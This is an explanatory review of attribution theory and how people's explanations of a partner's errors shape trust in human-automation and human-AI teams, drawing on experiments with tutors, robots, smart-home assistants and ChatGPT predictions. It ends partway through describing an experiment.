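# How people explain a partner's errors, and what this does to trust in human-automation and human-AI teams

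## Trust, errors and the causes people assign to them

When a team member makes a mistake, the people who depend on that member usually want to know why. They may decide that their partner lacks the skill, had too much to do at once, forgot something or was unlucky, or that the job was too hard. Psychologists call the cause a person settles on an *attribution*, and they have studied the attributions people make about one another since the 1950s. More recently, they and engineers have asked similar questions about machine partners, such as autopilots, robots and conversational AI systems. An error tends to reduce people's trust in the partner (a *trust penalty*). The attribution may affect how large that penalty is, and whether an apology or an explanation can restore trust (*trust repair*).

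Two remarks from a tutoring experiment give an idea of what such attributions sound like. Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026), in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, gave 27 students from introductory computer science courses two tutoring sessions by text chat, in which the students read short pieces of Python code and described in plain English what the code did. The students believed that one tutor was a person and the other an AI system. In fact the same researcher typed the replies in both sessions. (To explain why the "AI" was so slow, the team told students that they had delayed its answers on purpose, to leave time for reflection.)

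Students reported ten mistakes of fact or judgement, five by the supposed AI tutor and five by the supposed human tutor. In one case, the "AI" tutor accepted an answer that had the code discarding exactly the wrong items from a list. The student noticed this later, on seeing the model answers, but was unbothered: "just AI doesn't remember a lot, I guess". In another case, the "human" tutor rejected a correct answer, then quickly reversed the decision. "It's okay," that student said. "We humans make mistakes." Both students excused the error for different reasons, but the first student's reason was false because the "AI" tutor was a person.

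Vu and colleagues found no consistent difference in how students reacted to the two tutors' mistakes, and these two remarks are not enough to establish one. The incidents also differed in that the "human" tutor caught its own error, and students in general were more willing to play down a mistake that the tutor had admitted and corrected. The researchers did not check whether students believed what they had been told about who was typing, and several students said that the human tutor sounded like an AI. Vu and colleagues say only that they cannot rule out a difference, and that students might systematically explain human and AI errors in different ways.

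### Trust, and acting on it

*Trust in automation*, a much-cited 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation where the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be another human or a piece of automation, so the definition can be used to describe how errors affect trust in either. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies survey of research on mixed teams, adopts the same wording.

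Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, using a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. The behaviour in this case is *reliance*, which means acting on a partner's output or leaving a task to it. Because reliance also depends on intention and circumstances, a person can trust a partner without relying on it.

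People can rely on automation less or more than their trust in it would suggest. A hospital pharmacist may trust a program that checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations, but check the simple ones by eye on a busy night because the program takes a minute to load. Lee and See mention this kind of case, in which operators have no time to engage automation they trust, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Her colleague may think, perhaps correctly, that he is better than the program at spotting bad combinations, yet give it the routine cases so that he can phone the ward about a patient in trouble. The National Academies' committee describes this kind of case, in which relying on a weaker AI system is sensible because it lets a person attend to something more important.

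In experiments, people may follow a machine's advice less often after it errs because they trust it less, or because they have become busier or more confident in themselves. The committee points out that many studies nonetheless treat reliance as if it were trust.

A loss of trust after an error may be a correction or an overreaction, depending on how much the person trusted the partner before and how capable the partner is. Lee and See call trust *calibrated* when it matches what the partner can do. Trust above that level is overtrust, which can lead to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, for example, failed to step in after the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Trust below that level leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

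People can also calibrate their trust to particular functions of a system, which Lee and See call specificity. Someone who finds that a translation program mistranslates idioms has a reason to trust it less with idioms. Whether they should also trust it less with a train timetable depends on why it got the idioms wrong.

### What trust rests on

People trust a partner on several grounds, and an error need not damage all of them. Lee and See use three grounds that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed in 1995 for trust between people. *Ability* is the skill to do the job. *Integrity* means following principles that the trusting person accepts. *Benevolence* means the partner's motives are in line with that person's interests.

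When the tutor in the earlier example marks a correct answer wrong, the student sees the same red mark whatever the cause. If the tutor does not know Python, the error counts against ability. If the tutor knows Python but judged the answer without reading it and pretended to have read it, the error counts against integrity. If the tutor did not care whether the student learned anything, the error casts doubt on benevolence.

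For automation, Lee and See translate the three grounds into performance (what the system does), process (how its algorithms work and whether they suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as the designers intended). Performance corresponds closely to ability, but the other two correspond more loosely to their human counterparts. Unlike a person's motive, a machine's purpose belongs primarily to its designers, and an operator may never have been told what it was. In the tutoring study, eleven students openly questioned whether an AI could offer real connection or care, which suggests that some people had little reason to trust the "AI" tutor on the ground of benevolence. Lee and See add that trust based on a single ground is more fragile than trust based on several. If this holds for machines that users know only by their track record, an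 error weakens the only ground those users have for trust.

### Heider's distinction and Weiner's dimensions

People observe an outcome and infer its cause, such as a lack of ability or a lack of care. Attribution theory studies how they make that inference and what follows from it. Its founder, the psychologist Fritz Heider, wrote in 1958 that in everyday thinking the result of an action depends on factors within the person and factors within the environment. For example, people might say that a student failed an exam because she is bad at algebra or because the exam was too hard.

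Bernard Weiner, who built the most influential theory on this base, noted that people ask "why?" more often after failures than after successes, and thought they probably also ask it more after unexpected events. An error by a trusted partner is often both a failure and unexpected. His group's first scheme, from 1971, had two dimensions. *Locus*, which is Heider's distinction, is whether the cause lies inside or outside the person. *Stability* is whether the cause will last. *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion* (Weiner, 1985) illustrates stability with someone who succeeds in rowing across a lake. The narrowness of the lake and a helpful wind are both outside the rower, but the lake will still be narrow tomorrow, while the wind may have changed.

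Two dimensions were not enough to distinguish tiredness from lack of effort, since both are internal and temporary. People treat them very differently because a person can decide to try harder but usually cannot decide to stop being tired. The third dimension, *controllability*, is whether the person could have done otherwise.

Stability affects whether people expect a failure to recur. They expect it to if they think the cause will last, but may not if they think the cause is temporary. Controllability affects how people judge one another, including whom they help and whom they like. Locus matters most for self-esteem when the failure is one's own.

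The table sets out six causes that come up again and again when a partner errs.

| Cause of the error | Locus | Stability | Could the partner control it? | What is in dispute for a machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Inside | Stable | No | An update may change it overnight |
| Effort | Inside | Unstable | Yes | Whether a machine makes an effort at all |
| Task difficulty | Outside | Stable | No | Difficult for people, or for machines? |
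| Workload | Outside | Unstable | Usually not | Outside pressure, or a limit of the machine? |
| Forgetting | Inside | Unstable | Partly | A lapse, or a permanent limit on memory? |
| Luck | Outside | Unstable | No | The chance element may be inside the machine |

The table classifies ability, effort, task difficulty and luck as Weiner (1979) did in *A Theory of Motivation for Some Classroom Experiences*. "Effort" here means the effort made on that occasion, since Weiner counted a person's usual effort as stable. His own table doesn't include workload or forgetting, so their rows here are based on his definitions. People also have a reason to put less blame on a partner's ability when the partner is overloaded, which psychologists call discounting.

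Even for humans, the placements are only typical. By 1985 Weiner conceded that ability looks unstable if the person can learn, that people often see effort as a lasting trait ("she's lazy"), and that some think of luck as something a person has. In his view, the dimensions themselves stay fixed. The evidence for that is fairly good. When researchers asked people to rate or sort causes and looked for underlying patterns, they nearly always found locus and usually found stability and control as well. Weiner's later review, *The Contributions of an Attribution Approach to Emotion and Motivation*, calls the three properties and their links with emotion and expectation definitively replicable. But the studies behind the dimensions were about how people explain what happens to people, mostly in exams, sport, loneliness and marriage. It is reasonable to guess that the same dimensions organise how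 people explain a machine's errors, though this needs its own evidence.

### Where a machine does not fit the table

When a colleague forgets something, people normally expect her to remember it next time. The student who said that AI "doesn't remember a lot" was describing a lasting feature of AI systems. On Weiner's account, a stable cause like this should lead the student to expect AI to keep forgetting. The student was still forgiving, perhaps because they had never expected AI to remember much.

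Workload is also hard to classify as an internal or external cause. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, an experiment with a robot that sometimes froze mid-task, say such freezes often result from "limited processing capacity or system overload". Overload sounds like something that happens to the robot, while limited capacity sounds like a flaw in it, but both can describe the same event. The same ambiguity arises with a busy person, but observers know from their own experience roughly how much a person can handle, and few have a similar sense of what a robot can handle.

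Bad luck is hard to separate from a defect when the chance comes from the system itself. Language models commonly generate words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer and then a wrong one. If the system gets the question wrong one time in five, a user could fairly call a wrong answer bad luck or a sign of a defect. People who expect machines to perform almost without error (the *perfect automation schema*) may be more likely to call it a defect.

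Controllability is the hardest dimension to settle. In 1979 Weiner asked whether an outside cause can be controllable, and answered that it depends on how far back along the chain of causes one goes and on whose point of view one takes. A pupil cannot control a teacher's bias, for example, but the teacher can. The chain of causes behind a machine's error is long. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of apologies by chatbots, participants distinguished between "the code", "the programmer" and the company when they explained who was responsible for an error. A badly written program is inside the machine and beyond its control, but the programmer can control it. Whether "the partner" could have prevented the error therefore depends on who counts as the partner.

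People may also apply different standards to humans and AI. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), the researchers swapped the roles of a human user and an AI system, and participants judged the human to be more of a cause and more to blame. The researchers suggest that people may use different principles to pick out causes for humans and for AI, but a general habit of blaming whoever carries out the act could explain part of the result.

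### Kelley's three questions

Weiner's dimensions describe the causes people have settled on. The standard account of how people arrive at those causes is Harold Kelley's *covariation model* of 1967. Kelley proposed that people reason a little like experimenters, by checking which factors the outcome varies with.

When an AI assistant converts the dates in a spreadsheet and swaps the day and the month, three kinds of information described by Kelley can help people explain the error. *Consensus* is whether other assistants also fail on these dates, *distinctiveness* is whether this assistant fails only on them and not on, say, names and prices, and *consistency* is whether it fails on them every time. The fault seems to lie with the assistant if it swaps the dates on every run and also gets names and prices wrong, while other assistants convert the dates correctly. The spreadsheet is the more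 likely cause if every assistant swaps the dates, and this one does so every time but handles everything else correctly. If the assistant had always converted these dates correctly until today, people should look for something unusual about today.

McArthur (1972), in *The How and What of Why*, tested the whole model. She gave Yale undergraduates a questionnaire describing 16 short events, one of which was an error, "George translates the sentence incorrectly". Sixty-four students also received answers to Kelley's three questions, with every combination of answers appearing across the questionnaires, and 23 received none. The students then chose a cause for each event. When the answers all pointed to the person, students chose the person alone as the cause 86 per cent of the time, against 24 per cent with no information. When the answers pointed to the thing the person was dealing with, students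 chose that thing 61 per cent of the time, against 18 per cent with no information.

Distinctiveness explained about 22 per cent of the variance in blaming the person, consistency about 16 per cent and consensus only about 6 per cent. Students thus made relatively little use of how everyone else had done, although that is the information one would want when judging whether a task was hard. When they were given no information, they also tended to blame the person. For George's bad translation and three other everyday events, they blamed the person 35 times and the sentence, or its equivalent in the other events, three times.

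McArthur acknowledged that her method shows only that people can use this information when someone gives it to them, not whether they would look for it. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) provides a little evidence on this for robots. People watched a robot fail, placed a bet on it, and were asked for their reasons. In two groups, 14 of 30 and 12 of 28 people cited the earlier failure as a reason to bet against the robot. In two other groups, which saw different types of failure, only 5 of 26 and 3 of 30 said the failure had influenced their bet. So some people bring up a machine's record unprompted, and how many do so seems to depend on the kind of failure they saw. However, they were making predictions, and nobody had asked them what caused the failure.

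Kelley's questions get harder to answer when the partner is a machine. To answer "Do others fail here?", one has to know who the others are. If an AI system miscounts the letters in a word, a comparison with people suggests that the system is poor, since nearly every literate adult would have got it right. But if most AI systems make the same mistake, a comparison with them suggests that the task is the cause, and both comparisons are legitimate. Copies of one system raise a further problem, because ten copies failing in the same way are closer to one observation than to ten.

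Tabatabaei and colleagues came closer to directly testing the question about failing elsewhere. They had 54 people solve six puzzles with a robot arm that failed, by design, during three of them. For some participants, the robot failed the same way each time, by freezing for 15 seconds, putting a piece in the wrong place, or not closing its gripper. Others saw all three kinds of failure, one after another. Repeating one failure damaged trust and the robot's perceived intelligence less than varying the failures did.

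Kelley's model offers one possible explanation. Three different failures suggest that the robot is unreliable in general, while a gripper that never quite closes suggests a fault in one part. These causes differ in breadth. Locus and stability do not distinguish them, because both causes are inside the robot and both may last. Weiner considered adding breadth to his scheme under the name "globality", but held back in 1985 because no study had yet shown ordinary people using it. The robot experiment does not quite supply that evidence, since it measured trust and perceived intelligence, not the causes people had in mind. People may have found a familiar fault easier to anticipate and work around.

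## How the assigned cause sets the loss of trust

Several steps lie between a partner's error and a loss of trust. A person notices the error, decides what caused it, predicts from that cause how the partner will perform in future, and adjusts their trust accordingly. They may then change how much they rely on the partner. This sequence combines Weiner's link between stable causes and expectations with Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance. Experimenters commonly measure trust before and after an error and infer the steps in between.

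Presumably, people do not lose trust over an error they have not recognised. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, 326 people bet on whether a robot arm would put a disposable water bottle in the bin. In one video it binned a reusable thermos instead, and 42 per cent of participants took this for a success. The researchers scored confidence from −5 (sure that a coin toss was the better bet) to +5 (sure of the robot). Average confidence barely changed after the thermos video, but fell by 3.4 points among people who saw the robot push the bottle around because its gripper had not opened. However, the comparison across all five kinds of failure gave only weak evidence of a difference (p = 0.068 after correction).

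The sequence can also stop just before the last step if someone who has lost trust in a partner has nobody else to rely on.

### Tomlinson and Mayer's account

In *The Role of Causal Attribution Dimensions in Trust Repair*, Tomlinson and Mayer (2009) connected Weiner's three dimensions of a cause (locus, controllability and stability) to ability, benevolence and integrity. They propose that these dimensions explain when a bad outcome damages a partner's trustworthiness and how the partner can repair it. Their paper is theoretical and concerns trust between people.

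Suppose an accountant sends a client the wrong figures. If another department gave her a corrupted file, the cause is external, and her colleagues have little reason to think less of her. If the cause is internal, whether she could control it affects which ground for trusting her is weakened. Not understanding the tax rules is a lack of ability that she could not have fixed before sending the figures. If she skipped the final check to leave early, that was her choice, so it counts against her benevolence towards the client. If she also signed a form saying she had done the check, that counts against her integrity.

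In Weiner's theory, what people expect of someone after an error depends on how stable they think its cause is. Colleagues can expect good figures next month from someone whose error they blame on illness that day, but not from someone they think never checks anything.

In real cases, the causes can overlap. If she had turned down a course on the new tax rules, her ignorance would be partly her own doing, and the same error would cast doubt on both her ability and her commitment to the client.

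When a machine makes an error, users mostly lose trust in its ability (which Lee and See call performance), since few of them think that a machine such as a spreadsheet program has moral principles. If the cause was controllable, users may blame the people behind the machine. For example, if a company released a medical chatbot without testing its advice on doses, a wrong dose gives users a reason to doubt both the chatbot's performance and the company's integrity.

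Experiments give some support for the role of a cause's stability in trust between people. *A cognitive process model of trust repair* (Tomlinson, Nelson and Langlinais, 2021) reports two experiments on what happens after one person wrongs another. An extensive apology led victims to think that the cause was unlikely to recur. They then saw the wrongdoer as fairer and trusted them more. The paper also reports support for this sequence when the wrongdoer offered compensation or made structural changes. The role of fairness suggests that victims were not only predicting whether they would be wronged again.

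### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can show how much the assigned cause should change a forecast. The numbers in this example are hypothetical.

Suppose that partners are either weak or sound. A weak partner fails 40 per cent of ordinary tasks and a sound one 5 per cent. You have a new partner, and you think there is a 10 per cent chance that they are weak. Before seeing them work, you should expect them to fail an ordinary task with probability

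0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.085, or 8.5 per cent.

The partner then fails an ordinary task. The chance that they are weak is now

(0.10 × 0.40) ÷ 0.085 ≈ 0.471,

and the chance that they will fail the next ordinary task is

0.471 × 0.40 + 0.529 × 0.05 ≈ 0.215, or 21.5 per cent.

Now suppose that the failure came on a hard task instead, one that weak partners fail 60 per cent of the time and sound partners 30 per cent. The chance that the partner is weak rises only to

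(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.30) ≈ 0.182,

and the chance of failure on the next ordinary task is

0.182 × 0.40 + 0.818 × 0.05 ≈ 0.114, or 11.4 per cent.

One failure therefore raises the expected failure rate by 13 percentage points on ordinary tasks and by about 3 on hard ones. The increase is larger on ordinary tasks because weak partners fail eight times as often as sound ones on those tasks, but only twice as often on hard ones. This calculation illustrates discounting, but experiments on easy and hard tasks are needed to test whether people allow for task difficulty in this way.

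The locus and stability of the cause both affect this calculation. If the cause was external, such as a power cut that would have stopped any partner, weak and sound partners were equally likely to fail, and the forecast stays at 8.5 per cent. A failure caused by a headache that has since gone is also a poor guide to how the partner will perform tomorrow, because the cause was temporary.

The forecast in this example does not depend on controllability. A lazy partner and an unskilled one get the same forecast if they will fail equally often, but people may be angry with the lazy one and feel sorry for the other. Such blame can reduce trust even if the forecast stays the same. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* (2025), a study of online health consultations, argues that trust is harder to repair than to build because broken trust brings negative emotions and worry about further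 harm. The example also leaves out how much damage the error did, and it assumes that you know how often each kind of partner fails. People rarely know this about a colleague, and they may know even less about a new AI system.

### Why failures move trust more than successes

If the partner in the example succeeds at an ordinary task, the expected failure rate falls from 8.5 to 7.3 per cent, a much smaller change than the 13 percentage points after a failure. Most partners succeed at most ordinary tasks, so one more success is weak evidence of which kind of partner this is.

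Trust in real machines is lopsided too. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) showed 75 people 150 pictures for two seconds each, then tested their memory in 40 trials. In each trial, people chose which of two pictures they had seen before, got a recommendation from an automated aid and chose again. They then learned whether their final choice was right, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group.

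Correct recommendations raised trust by an average of 1.2 to 1.9 points, and wrong ones lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0. The loss was larger when the person's final answer was also wrong, which is a form of outcome bias. Wrong recommendations still changed trust more than correct ones when the person's own performance was the same. For example, when people's first and final answers were both right, correct recommendations raised trust by 1.2 points and wrong ones lowered it by 3.7.

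Earlier experiments had found a similar imbalance with only one or two failures. In a 1992 study by Lee and Moray, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant in which a pump failed twice in 50 trials. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and dropped sharply each time it failed. Yang and colleagues found that the imbalance persists when failures are common, with as many as 12 in 40 trials.

Yang's group calls this pattern negativity bias, but it need not be an overreaction. The group has modelled trust with a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a success rate. In its simplest form, such a model has two running totals, one for successes and one for failures, and the expected reliability is the successes' share of the whole. With eight successes and two failures, the share is 80 per cent. One more success raises it to 82 per cent, while one more failure lowers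 it to 73. The failure has four times the effect, although both events count equally. (As the totals grow, each new event matters less, which fits the group's observation that trust settles down over repeated use.)

By this standard, losing about three times as much trust after a failure as one gains after a success is reasonable for an aid that is right 80 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough, because a trust rating is not a probability. The imbalance should be much larger for a 90 per cent aid than for a 70 per cent one, but Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of reliability on the size of the adjustments. People may therefore have had a fairly fixed reaction to failures that happened to be about right for the 80 per cent aid. Even so, they ended up trusting the more reliable aids more, because the less reliable ones had failed more often. After the last trial, trust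 averaged 57, 74 and 82 for the 70, 80 and 90 per cent aids.

Yang and colleagues did not ask people why the aid had erred, but they found that correct advice raised trust more when the person had first chosen wrongly (1.9 points against 1.2). They describe this as a contrast effect, in which the aid looks better compared with the person's own failure. The result also fits the idea that people give more credit for success on a task they found hard.

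A few successes can be enough to restore trust. In the betting study, people watched the robot succeed twice after its failure, and by the end they again regarded it as reliable, whatever kind of failure they had seen. However, they were watching videos, had two dollars at stake on each bet, and saw the robot fail only once.

### A robot that fails three times

If people lose more trust when they attribute an error to a stable cause, they might trust a partner less when it keeps failing in the same way than when it fails differently each time, because a repeated failure looks like a lasting defect. The robot experiment by Tabatabaei and colleagues provides a partial test of this. Participants and the robot took turns placing the pieces of a tangram, a puzzle in which seven flat shapes make up a picture. The robot failed during the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. Eighteen people saw the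 same kind of failure three times, and 36 saw three different kinds.

Average trust, on a seven-point scale, fell from 6.66 before any failure to 5.69 after the first. Trust did not differ significantly between people who saw the same failure repeated and people who saw varied failures (p = 0.36). The varied-failure group did rate the robot as less intelligent after the second failure, but this difference only just reached significance and had disappeared by the third. The statistical tests therefore support much less than the study's headline finding that repeating one failure did less damage than varying the failures.

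So the experiment does not establish that repeated failures reduce trust less than varied ones. It also gives no sign that they reduce it more, but with only 18 people in one group, it could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

One reason may be that the cause was about equally stable in both groups. The robot failed in every second puzzle for both, so everyone had grounds to expect more failures. The groups differed in whether people could tell which failure was coming. Tabatabaei and colleagues also suggest that predictability may explain the result. A robot with one familiar fault is no more reliable than before, but its failures do less harm, so it may still help people reach their goals.

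Two studies that Tabatabaei and colleagues cite fit this explanation. Professional dancers came to trust an unpredictable robot as they got better at anticipating its movements. Logistics staff came to trust an imperfect AI planning system more as they learned to anticipate its suggestions and make small corrections.

A lasting cause can therefore have two opposite effects on trust, because it makes further errors more likely but also easier to prepare for. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much the person can do about the errors. A tangram player can pick up a piece that the robot has missed, but a passenger who knows that a self-driving taxi brakes late at junctions can do little about it. To test this explanation directly, researchers would need to ask people what they thought was wrong with the robot and what they expected to go wrong next. Tabatabaei and colleagues asked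 instead how severe the failures seemed and how the robot's reactions had affected people.

Those reactions had a clearer effect on trust than the sequence of failures did. Each participant saw three versions, one after each failure:

- With no awareness, the robot carried on as if nothing had happened.
- With partial awareness, it said that something might have gone wrong, apologised, and asked the person to make any fixes that were needed.
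- With full awareness, it named the failure and apologised. If it had misplaced a piece or failed to pick one up, it also corrected the error.

After the robot misplaced a piece or failed a grasp, people trusted it more if it showed partial or full awareness than if it showed none. Trust did not differ significantly between partial and full awareness, even though only the fully aware robot fixed its error.

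One attributional explanation is that participants saw the robot's silence as a further defect. A robot that moves an empty gripper across the table has failed to grasp a piece and apparently cannot detect the failure. One participant said that the lack of reaction "made it look like it could not think". But the partially and fully aware robots both apologised and gave people a better idea of what to do. Another participant was "very lost and unsure whether to help or not" when the robot said nothing. The experiment cannot separate the value of awareness from that of an apology or clear guidance.

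Awareness made no significant difference when the tangram robot froze. People ranked freezing as the least severe of its three failures, and one described it as "processing time". But in the betting study, a freeze of the same length lowered confidence by about 2.5 points, the second-largest drop of the five failures. A pause is easier to explain as thinking if the robot then finishes the job. The tangram robot went on to place its piece, whereas the robot in the betting study gave up and returned to its resting position.

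The order of failures may also matter. Tabatabaei and colleagues report that trust fell more sharply when a severe failure followed a mild one than when it followed another severe one. They suggest that people expect the robot to be fairly steady after a mild failure, so a severe one surprises them more.

### When one component fails

Many machines have several automated parts, and when one fails, users have to decide whether the failure is evidence about how reliable the others are. Researchers call trust *component-specific* when users change their trust only in the part that failed, and *system-wide* when their trust in the other parts changes too.

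In several experiments, one unreliable aid lowered people's trust in the reliable aids they used with it, though less than it lowered trust in itself. This effect is known as "pull-down". *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reviews studies that found it when people monitored aircraft gauges or identified targets with the help of drones. In one study, the effect persisted even though the researchers gave the four drones different colours, sizes and wing shapes.

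Lopez and colleagues tried giving the components different voices. Their 82 participants set the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or through voice assistants. Half had one assistant for the whole house, and the other half had a separate assistant for each room, each with its own name and voice. Everything worked for the first 12 trials. Over the next 48, the living-room lights failed 40 per cent of the time, and the assistant reported each failure aloud.

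| Average trust (0 to 100) | Before the failures | After the failures |
|---|---|---|
| One voice: living room | 47 | 21 |
| One voice: the other three rooms | 45 to 46 | 63 to 68 |
| Four voices: living room | 45 | 24 |
| Four voices: the other three rooms | 44 to 46 | 41 to 43 |

Trust in the living-room lights fell in both groups. Trust in the other rooms did not change significantly in the four-voice group but rose in the one-voice group, so distrust did not spread between components that shared a voice. Lopez and colleagues still class this as system-wide trust because ratings of the other components changed when one component failed.

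The rise may be another contrast effect, with the working lights looking better beside the faulty ones. People may also have been adjusting to the evidence, since they had rated flawless components at only about 46 out of 100. But people with four voices saw equally flawless performance in those three rooms, and their trust did not rise. The number of voices also did not significantly affect how often people used the assistants. Both groups used the living-room automation less after it became unreliable.

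Lopez and colleagues offer two reasons why pull-down appears in some experiments but not others. Participants in the studies that found it often worked under time pressure or had a second task, which left them less time and attention to judge each component separately. Most were also new to the system. In Lee and Moray's pasteurisation studies, which ran over several days, trust in one subsystem could change without affecting trust in the others.

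The cause a user assigns to one component's fault also affects whether it makes sense to trust the others less. If four drones run the same software, a software fault in one is evidence about the other three, so some loss of trust in all of them is sensible, but a cracked lens on one drone is no reason to trust the others less. Pull-down, the loss of trust in other components after one fails, is a mistake only when the components are independent, and users may have no way to know whether they are.

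Users may also blame the wrong component. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people commanded a fleet in a series of naval battles lasting up to seven minutes each. Every minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defence and another how many to send on the attack. The effects of a decision often appeared only later in the battle. After a bad result, players tended to blame one of the advisers, often wrongly, and changed decisions that had little to do with the loss. Parakh and Feigh inferred this from what players did in the next game. A player who makes this mistake may start to ignore good advice about defence because an attack went badly.

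## Errors on easy tasks and errors on hard tasks

If a colleague mistranslates a line of medieval poetry, people can attribute the mistake to the poem's difficulty, but if she mistranslates "good morning", they start to wonder whether she knows the language. This can be sound reasoning, as the example with Bayes' rule showed.

To reason this way, people have to know which tasks are hard for the partner. Their own experience is usually a good guide when the partner is another person, but it can mislead them when the partner is a machine.

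### How difficulty enters the inference

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, model how people judge performance within a field such as mathematics. In their Ability Model, each partner has one level of ability and each task has one level of difficulty. More ability never lowers the chance of success, and more difficulty never raises it. The model also assumes that failing an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one, and that succeeding at a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability than succeeding at an easy one.

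Exam designers use models with these properties to estimate how good pupils are at a subject. In a simple version, the chance of success is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)), where e is about 2.718.

The table shows this formula's results for a weak partner (ability 0) and a strong partner (ability 2) on an easy task (difficulty −2) and a hard task (difficulty 2).

| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
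| Weak partner fails | 12% | 88% |
| Strong partner fails | 2% | 50% |
| Weak partner's failure rate ÷ strong partner's | 6.6 | 1.8 |
| Strong partner's success rate ÷ weak partner's | 1.1 | 4.2 |

Strong partners hardly ever fail the easy task, but half of them fail the hard one, so a failure on the easy task is stronger evidence that a partner is weak.

Dreyfuss and Raux's hypothesis is that people apply this model to AI systems and also assume that what is difficult for people is difficult for AI. They call this *human projection*, and write it as

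perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI,

where λ is a number from 0 to 1. At 0, people know exactly which tasks are hard for the AI. At 1, they go entirely by what is hard for people. Dreyfuss and Raux do not regard projection as a simple blunder. Someone with little experience of a complicated system may sensibly start from what they know about people, and designers often encourage this by making AI systems seem human.

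How hard a task is for people can differ greatly from how hard it is for an AI. ChatGPT passed a business-school course in operations management when it could still miscount the letter r in "strawberry". Researchers call this uneven profile of abilities a *jagged frontier*. The profile also changes as developers release new models, so what a user has learned about one version may not hold for the next.

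If weak AI systems failed four times as often as strong ones on every task, whether or not people find it easy, one failure should multiply the odds that a system is weak by four. Someone who expects the human pattern in the table would multiply the odds by 6.6 after a failure on an easy task, and so lose too much confidence in the system. After a failure on a hard task, they would multiply the odds by only 1.8 and lose too little confidence.

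A machine may also not have a single level of ability. Dreyfuss and Raux acknowledge that the model may not hold if different partners are good at different kinds of task. A system that cannot count the letters in "strawberry" may still be excellent at algebra, so its failure at even an easy counting task is poor evidence about its algebra.

### Errors that people notice

Evidence that errors on easy tasks are especially damaging to trust predates chatbots. In a 2006 study by Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson, people searched for targets with an automated aid. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the second, it erred either on difficult trials only or on both kinds, and its errors were either misses or false alarms.

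In both experiments, people whose aid made errors on easy trials trusted it less than people whose aid made errors only on difficult ones. They also disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where a person is most likely to need help. They became more willing to report a target, and they performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

These people may have inferred that an aid that fails on easy trials must be even worse on difficult ones, or they may just have noticed the easy errors more. *Learning From the Slips of Others*, a study of brain responses to automated agents' errors, favours an explanation like the second, that a machine's errors stand out when people can easily do the task themselves. Yang and colleagues found a hint of this in their picture-memory experiment, where a wrong recommendation reduced trust slightly more when the person had already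 got the answer right alone, though the difference was marginal.

An experiment with simple labels gives an idea of how much noticing errors matters. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, used sentences that people had written to describe either a laptop or a jacket. First, 54 crowd workers guessed which product each sentence described. Every worker guessed correctly on "easy" sentences, such as a request for pockets and a hood. About 70 to 80 per cent did so on "difficult" sentences, and roughly half on "impossible" ones, such as a remark about buying a cheap new one.

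Another 225 people then each checked 30 labelled sentences and estimated how many of the labels were correct. Among them, three groups of 45 people saw equal numbers of easy, difficult and impossible sentences, with eight wrong labels. The errors were all on easy sentences for one group, difficult sentences for another and impossible sentences for the third. The true accuracy was 73 per cent in all three groups.

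| Where the eight errors fell | Labels people rejected while checking | Accuracy they estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 36% | 66% |
| Difficult sentences | 21% | 73% |
| Impossible sentences | 14% | 78% |

The three estimates differ significantly, in the order the Ability Model would suggest, but the middle column supports a simpler explanation. People in the easy-error group seem to have reported roughly the number of errors they thought they had seen. They rejected about 11 of the 30 labels (nearly all the real errors, plus about three correct labels on the more ambiguous sentences), and their later estimates imply about ten errors. There is no sign that they gave each easy error extra weight.

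People in the impossible-error group rejected only about four labels. They accepted 67 per cent of the labels on the impossible sentences, although only 20 per cent of those labels were correct. Some participants said they had accepted the label when in doubt. Doubt could also lower people's estimates of accuracy when every label was correct. They estimated 95 per cent accuracy if all the sentences were easy, but only 82 per cent if some were ambiguous.

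Papenmeier and colleagues deliberately did not tell participants who or what had assigned the labels. Their results show that errors on easy tasks lower people's estimates of accuracy, but they do not show that people assume tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for machines.

### Predicting one task from another

Dreyfuss and Raux told people whether an answer was right, so participants did not have to notice errors themselves. They collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT, now long out of date, answered 82 per cent of the problems correctly, against 67 per cent for the average person. It failed about one problem in five at every level of human difficulty, so a problem's difficulty for people barely helped predict whether ChatGPT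 would solve it.

In the first experiment, 911 people predicted ChatGPT's performance and 222 predicted a randomly chosen person's. Participants were paid for accurate predictions. Each made a forecast for one problem, learned whether the AI or person they were predicting had solved a different problem, and then revised the forecast.

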